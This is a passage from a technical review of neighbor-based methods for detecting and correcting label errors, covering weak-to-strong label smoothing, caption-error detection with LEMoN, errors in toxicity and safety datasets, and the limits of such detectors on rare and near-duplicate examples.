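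Its result on CodeXGLUE is also hard to explain. Only 33% of its changes there were right. With two classes, the other 67% must have turned correct labels into wrong ones, so the error rate should have risen clearly above 20%. The starting error rate may have been lower than stated.

On CIFAR-10, Docta's two versions left about 10% of labels wrong after symmetric noise, but 24% to 28% after class-dependent or instance-dependent noise. Relabeler left 5% to 10% wrong for all three types of noise.

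Better labels also produced a better classifier on AG News. Accuracy was 71.2% with the noisy labels, 73.4% after correction by Docta's ranking version and 75.5% after correction by Relabeler. Nguyen and colleagues don't report results for dropping the suspicious examples instead of correcting them.

### Smoothing toward the strong model's answers

These experiments used artificial errors or images from the web. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Lang and colleagues, applies a neighbor graph to labels from a real weak language model. The student was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its weak supervisor was either GPT-2 or a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

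The method first trains the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly, using a separate dataset with true answers. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student's own answer becomes the label. Every other question keeps its weak label, but the method smooths it:

new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of the labels in the batch

The weights depend on how similar the student's embeddings are. The average includes both the student's confident answers and other weak labels, so smoothing moves a label toward the student's answers only where the student answered similar questions confidently.

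Smoothing can rarely change a decision because the original label keeps 90% of the weight. The weak labels are probabilities, and only those between about 0.44 and 0.56 can cross one half. The average also includes the question's own label. If all embeddings had length 1 and a question had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to each of the other 31 in its batch, its own label would make up 83% of the average, and its neighbors would have less than 2% of the total influence.

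The table shows accuracy, in percent, with the 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor on three question-answering datasets.

| Training labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Smoothed weak labels | 89.9 | 82.3 | 81.4 |
| Student's confident answers and weak labels | 90.2 | 83.1 | 83.1 |
| Student's confident answers and smoothed weak labels | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |

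Adding smoothing to the student's own answers raised accuracy only slightly. The second row is closer to the basic idea of judging weak labels by their neighbors, because all its labels come from the weak model. Smoothing alone gained 1.8 points on SciQ and 1.4 on BoolQ but nothing on CosmosQA. These gains are surprisingly large for such a small adjustment, and it's unclear how much of them is chance without figures for the variation between runs. Choosing when to use the student's own answers helped more consistently, but it required true answers from another dataset.

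### Correct the label or drop it?

Lang and colleagues compared relabeling with filtering by the cut statistic in their work on rule-based labels. On Yelp reviews, they replaced the labels that had the worst scores with the majority label of their neighbors. They varied how many labels they replaced, but the resulting training set was mostly no more accurate than the original. Relabeling also largely failed to improve the end model, whereas filtering usually helped.

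This fits their warning that a vote can spread wrong labels among hard examples near the class boundary. Their drawing of this shows a vote among four neighbors overwriting correct labels near the boundary, while the cut statistic selects only correctly labeled examples.

Relabeling worked for Stromberg and colleagues because their errors were random and most of their classes were well separated. Lang and colleagues studied errors that depended on the text, using pretrained embeddings that had not been trained on the task. They limit their conclusion to the representations they studied.

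The accuracy of the flags also matters. Suppose 200 of 1,000 two-class labels are wrong, and a detector flags 200 labels. Relabeling the flagged labels corrects those that were wrong but introduces an error wherever the original label was right.

| Flags that are right | Wrong after dropping | Correct labels after dropping | Wrong after relabeling | Correct labels after relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
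| 40% | 15% | 680 | 24% | 760 |
| 60% | 10% | 720 | 16% | 840 |
| 90% | 2.5% | 780 | 4% | 960 |

In all three cases, dropping the flagged labels leaves a higher share of correct labels, while relabeling them leaves a larger number of correct labels. When a share e of the labels in each class is wrong and the errors are random, Lang and colleagues' bound on the end model's error is proportional to 1/((1 − 2e)√n), where n is the number of labels. By this formula, dropping is better when fewer than about 70% of the flagged labels are actually wrong, and relabeling is better above that.

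Dang and colleagues' results for concentrated errors fit this pattern. Relabeling beat removal on Snippets, where about 80% of the flagged labels were wrong, but not on IMDb, where 60% were. Two datasets are weak evidence for an exact cut-off, especially since Snippets has eight classes.

The formula also treats all examples as equally useful. Dropping examples removes mainly hard ones, and the mini-ImageNet results suggest that a student can learn something useful even from mislabeled examples. Relabeling keeps the hard examples but risks teaching the student wrong answers on them, where correct labels would help most. Neither option has reliably worked with labels from a weak language model, since EleutherAI's students did poorly when trained on either filtered or neighbor-corrected labels.

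Neighbors may be more useful for labeling examples that have no weak label. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work that got good results by extending rule-based labels to nearby examples that no rule covered. Extending labels this way can't overwrite a correct label, and it helps if most uncovered examples lie closer to correctly labeled examples than to mislabeled ones.

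## Benchmarks and naturally occurring label errors

Researchers who plant label errors know which labels are wrong, so they can count how many errors a detector catches and how many correct labels it flags. But they also choose what the errors look like, which makes planted errors less realistic than naturally occurring ones. Usually nobody knows where the natural errors are, so researchers have to judge a detector indirectly, by training a model on the filtered data or by asking people to check some of the flagged labels.

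### Judging a filter by the model it produces

Zhu and colleagues took the first approach with Clothing1M, the million shopping photographs, because they had no true labels for computing an F1 score. Filtering raised the highest test accuracy reached during training from 70.3% to 72.5% with CLIP features, and to 73.6% with the ImageNet network after its brief warm-up on noisy labels. Adjusting the training loss with HOC's estimated flip rates gave 73.4%, only slightly below the better filtering result.

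Test accuracy doesn't measure how many of the dropped labels were wrong. If about 38% of the labels in Clothing1M are wrong, as Wu and colleagues' figure for TopoFilter suggests, then at least 19% of the remaining labels were still wrong after the better filter dropped 23% of the images. The CLIP filter dropped 30%, which could have left as few as 11% wrong, yet it led to a less accurate model. It may have dropped more correctly labeled images, or more images that were useful for training.

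### Finding wrong captions

Errors also occur in data without a fixed list of classes, such as image captions. Two correct captions rarely match word for word, so a detector can't simply count matching labels. Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2024), in *LEMoN*, measure distances between captions instead. They embed images and captions with CLIP, which places an image close to text that describes it, and compute

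score = d + β × s_n + γ × s_m

- d is the cosine distance between the image and its caption.
- s_n is based on the k most similar images. It averages the distances between their captions and the caption being checked.
- s_m is based on the k most similar captions. It averages the distances between their images and the image being checked.

A high score suggests that a caption is wrong. For example, if a photograph of a train has a caption about a plane, the caption is far from the image in the embedding space, similar images have captions about trains, and similar captions belong to images of planes.

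Both averages give less weight to some neighbors. For an image x with caption y, and neighboring images x_j with captions y_j,

s_n = (1/k) × Σ d(y, y_j) × exp(−τ₁ × d(x, x_j)) × exp(−τ₂ × d(x_j, y_j))

The first exponential reduces the influence of distant neighbors, and the second reduces the influence of neighbors whose own captions look wrong. The default settings are k = 30, β = γ = 5, τ₁ = 0.1 and τ₂ = 5. With these settings, if a neighbor's caption is 0.1 farther from its image, the neighbor's weight is multiplied by 0.61. The first exponential has little effect because cosine distance can't exceed 2, so this factor never falls below 0.82.

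Two of the test datasets contain real label errors from the web. Both have fixed classes, so s_n counts mismatched labels. The table shows the ROC AUC for ranking wrong labels above correct ones.

| Detector | mini-ImageNet | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|
| AUM (trains a classifier) | 0.831 | 0.704 |
| SimiFeat-R | 0.681 | 0.636 |
| Deep k-NN | 0.832 | 0.715 |
| Image–label distance only | 0.893 | 0.698 |
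| LEMoN, default settings | 0.895 | 0.726 |
| LEMoN, tuned on known errors | 0.900 | 0.731 |

SimiFeat is at a disadvantage here because it gives only yes-or-no flags, while AUC rewards a detailed ranking. On mini-ImageNet, comparing an image directly with its class name worked much better than comparing its label with its neighbors' labels. On Stanford Cars, comparing labels with neighbors' worked slightly better, as it did for human errors in CIFAR. This method requires only that images of the same class are close together, which may be easier for obscure car models than having CLIP connect an image with its class name.

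The caption errors were planted by swapping 40% of the captions. The tuned version of LEMoN beat image–caption distance alone on three of four datasets, but the default version did worse than distance alone on three of the four. Tuning required 100 to 500 examples with known errors.

A better embedding could help much more than adding neighbors. In one test, the researchers swapped radiology reports between chest X-rays with the same disease label:

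| Embedding model | Image–report distance only | LEMoN, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, trained on general biomedical data | 0.641 | 0.704 |
| CLIP trained on the X-rays with the swapped reports | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| CheXzero, trained on X-rays with correct reports | 0.884 | 0.885 |

Using the neighbors added six points with the weakest embedding and almost nothing with the strongest. The CLIP model trained on the swapped reports did better than BiomedCLIP, probably because it had learned from the same kind of X-rays and reports, but it scored 11 to 12 points lower than CheXzero.

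The choice of detector made little difference to captioning models. The researchers fine-tuned one on the MSCOCO dataset and used BLEU-4 to measure how closely its captions matched human-written ones. The score was 35.0 without filtering, 37.8 after filtering by image–caption distance, 38.0 after filtering with LEMoN and 37.9 with only correct captions.

A new CLIP model trained on all 2.9 million image–caption pairs from the web performed better than one trained on only the million pairs that looked most reliable. This was true whether LEMoN or the simpler filter selected the pairs, though LEMoN's selection worked marginally better.

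### Most of the top flags were false alarms

Zhang and colleagues also searched four datasets for errors that were already there. For each dataset, they checked the 200 labels or captions that each method ranked as most suspicious, without knowing which method had chosen them. The table shows the percentage that were wrong.

| Dataset | Image–text distance only | LEMoN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
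| CIFAR-100 | 11.0 | 20.5 |
| Flickr30k captions | 32.5 | 41.0 |
| MSCOCO captions | 19.5 | 25.5 |

Across all four datasets, 194 of LEMoN's 800 most confident flags were errors, compared with 137 for the simpler method. Using neighbors helped, but about three-quarters of LEMoN's flags were still false alarms.

This is consistent with its high AUC on planted errors, because precision depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of wrong labels and flags 10% of correct ones. If 40% of labels are wrong, 86% of its flags are right, but if only 1% of labels are wrong, just 8% of its flags are right. Results from heavily corrupted data can therefore make a detector seem far more precise than it would be on a carefully labeled dataset.

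### Errors in language-model safety data

A model trained on unsafe answers labeled "safe" may learn to give such answers. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for such errors in 11 datasets they built from five public collections. They embedded the texts with a pretrained sentence encoder and applied SimiFeat's ranking method.

| Dataset | Labels flagged |
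|---|---|
| Civil Comments (seven datasets, one per type of harmful content) | 2.2% to 5.7% |
| PKU SafeRLHF | 4.5% |
| PKU BeaverTails | 7.0% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.4% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.1% |

The average was 6.16%. The paper calls these label errors, but people checked only a small sample of them.

Some of the errors came from how the researchers converted the data. The Harmless collection records which of two conversations is less harmful. The researchers labeled that one harmless and the other harmful, although both could be harmful. For Red-Team, they split conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. One flagged "harmful" exchange contains only a request for help with a plan and an offer to help.

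Human annotators reviewed the toxicity labels of 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged comments in Civil Comments. They found 415 wrong labels among the flagged comments and 189 among the unflagged ones. So 58.5% of the flags were false alarms, but a flagged label was about twice as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues report that the method detected 68.7% of the errors (415 of 604). However, flagged comments made up half of this sample but only about 5% of the full dataset. After adjustment for this difference, about 20% of all toxicity labels would be wrong by the annotators' standard, and the method would have found only about a tenth of them.

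The false alarms were mostly in one direction:

| Change suggested by the method | Annotators agreed | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic to toxic | 342 | 561 |
| Toxic to non-toxic | 73 | 24 |

Making all 1,000 changes would raise the number of wrong labels from 415 to 585. But it would also raise the labels' F1 score for identifying toxic comments from 10% to 54%, because the original labels missed nearly all the toxic comments in this group. The changes could therefore help when missing a toxic comment is much worse than flagging a harmless one.

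That may explain why models trained on the changed labels did better. Measured against the annotators' labels for the 2,000 comments, BERT's F1 rose from 47% to 54% and GPT-2's from 41% to 55%. Half of those comments had been flagged, so the test gives flagged comments far more weight than they have in the full dataset.

Flags can also save reviewers time. Zhu, Wang and colleagues assume that 3% of all comments are toxic but labeled non-toxic. Under that assumption, a reviewer who checks flagged comments would need to read about 91% fewer comments to find the same number of these errors than one who checks randomly chosen comments labeled non-toxic. If the true share were 10%, the reviewer would need to read about 69% fewer.

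### Comparisons with other kinds of detector

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) is a broad comparison of detectors, but it covers only those that use the predictions a classifier makes during ordinary training. It excludes neighbor votes in a pretrained model's feature space because these depend on outside data.

Their tests use image and tabular datasets, with both planted and real errors. Each detector flags as many labels as are actually wrong, and its score is the share of wrong labels it misses. At that cut-off, precision and recall are equal, so the score is simply 1 minus F1. The most reliable detector averages the classifier's predicted probabilities over all training epochs, then scores each label by

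log(highest average probability of any other class / average probability of the given label)

If these averages are 0.6 and 0.3, the score is log 2, or 0.69. No detector was best in every setting.

The LEMoN results partly fill the gap. AUM, which averages a similar margin over training, did about as well as deep k-NN on the two datasets with web errors and better on human errors in CIFAR-100. Pretrained neighbors therefore have no clear general advantage in accuracy, although using them avoids training a classifier for each dataset.

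Dobles Montalvan and colleagues compared their five-neighbor vote on Google Play apps with a detector that looks for apps with unusual features and another that looks for labels that disagree with a classifier's prediction. At their default settings, all three detectors flagged 7,598 apps in common. The researchers tried removing the apps each detector flagged, the apps all three flagged, and the apps at least one flagged. None of these removals improved predictions of which apps would disappear, and removing more apps hurt the predictions more.

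Two malware scanners provided some outside evidence. Among removed apps that both scanners classified as malicious, flagged apps appeared as little as 0.43 times as often as expected. This suggests that flagged "removed" labels are less likely than others to reflect a real policy violation. But typical malicious apps may be flagged less often simply because they are typical. Among stable apps that the scanners classified as harmless, flagged apps were no more common than expected after accounting for the apps' ages.

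A model trained only on apps that all three detectors flagged had a test AUC of 0.25, so it tended to rank apps in reverse order. This doesn't show that the flagged labels were wrong, because two of the detectors select apps whose labels contradict the usual pattern, and a model trained on those apps would learn the opposite pattern even if every label were right.

*Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (Ali, Kang and Seneviratne, 2026) combines eight label-error detectors, including a vote of 15 neighbors and label spreading with α = 0.2. These two use the datasets' own standardized features. A small network uses 19 properties of the dataset, such as its size and class balance, to predict how much weight each detector should get. On average, the combination ranked wrong labels about as well as confident learning alone, doing better on some datasets and worse on others.

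The planted errors make the test hard to interpret. They were created by fitting a logistic regression to the original labels and changing the labels to which it gave the lowest probability. With two classes, the regression usually predicts the other class for these examples, so changing their labels makes them match its predictions. A correct but atypical label then becomes a wrong label that looks typical. A neighbor vote would often flag the original label and accept the wrong one.

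### Rare and ambiguous examples

Rare examples can fail a neighbor check even when their labels are right. If a class has m examples and the check uses k neighbors, no example can have more than m − 1 neighbors from its class, so neighborhood label consistency can't exceed (m − 1)/k when all labels are correct. With eight examples and 30 neighbors, the maximum is 0.23. Zhu and colleagues criticize detectors that train on noisy labels because rare correct examples may be harder for a network to learn than common errors, but neighbor votes have a similar weakness.

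A common class can contain rare kinds of examples too. Zhang and colleagues warn that LEMoN may flag unusual concepts, dialect phrases and images of minority groups, and that deleting them could bias a model trained on the remaining data. They recommend sending flagged examples to experts instead of removing them automatically.

A rare label doesn't always get more false alarms. In the toxicity data, where only 14% of the comments were labeled toxic, the method flagged about 3% of the toxic labels and 5% of the non-toxic ones, and its flags on toxic labels were right more often. Ranking each label's comments separately probably helped, but it wouldn't protect an unusual kind of non-toxic comment from false alarms.

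Ambiguous examples may have no single correct label. Zhu, Wang and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if its toxicity score reached 0.3, meaning that about 30% of the original raters had called it toxic. Many of those labels would be wrong under a majority standard. In the safety data, the method relabeled an answer about lock-picking tools from "safe" to "unsafe". It also relabeled, from "unsafe" to "safe", an answer that mostly explained how vaccines supposedly cause autism before saying that no scientific evidence supports the link. Whether these changes are corrections depends on the safety policy.

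A label can also be right for one purpose and wrong for another. When a developer withdraws a harmless game from Google Play, the label "removed" correctly describes the game's status but is misleading evidence of a policy violation.

### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicates can make a correct label look wrong or a wrong one look correct. In the Harmless data, the two conversations in a pair always have opposite labels but often differ only in the last reply. Each conversation's nearest neighbor is therefore likely to be its partner, so their labels disagree even when both are correct. This may partly explain why the method estimated that harmful and harmless conversations were equally likely to receive either label, as if the labels contained no information.

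Near-duplicates with the same wrong label have the opposite effect, because each makes the other's label look correct. A group of cloned spam apps that Google hasn't yet caught would all be labeled "stable", so a neighbor vote could pass them all. The proof that LEMoN's neighbor terms do better than chance rules out this situation by assuming that no image with the same content as a mislabeled one has a caption with the same wrong meaning.

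Zhang and colleagues checked only the most suspicious labels, which won't reveal these errors. Zhu, Wang and colleagues checked unflagged comments and could have found some there, but they don't say how many of the 189 wrong labels among them had neighbors with the same error.
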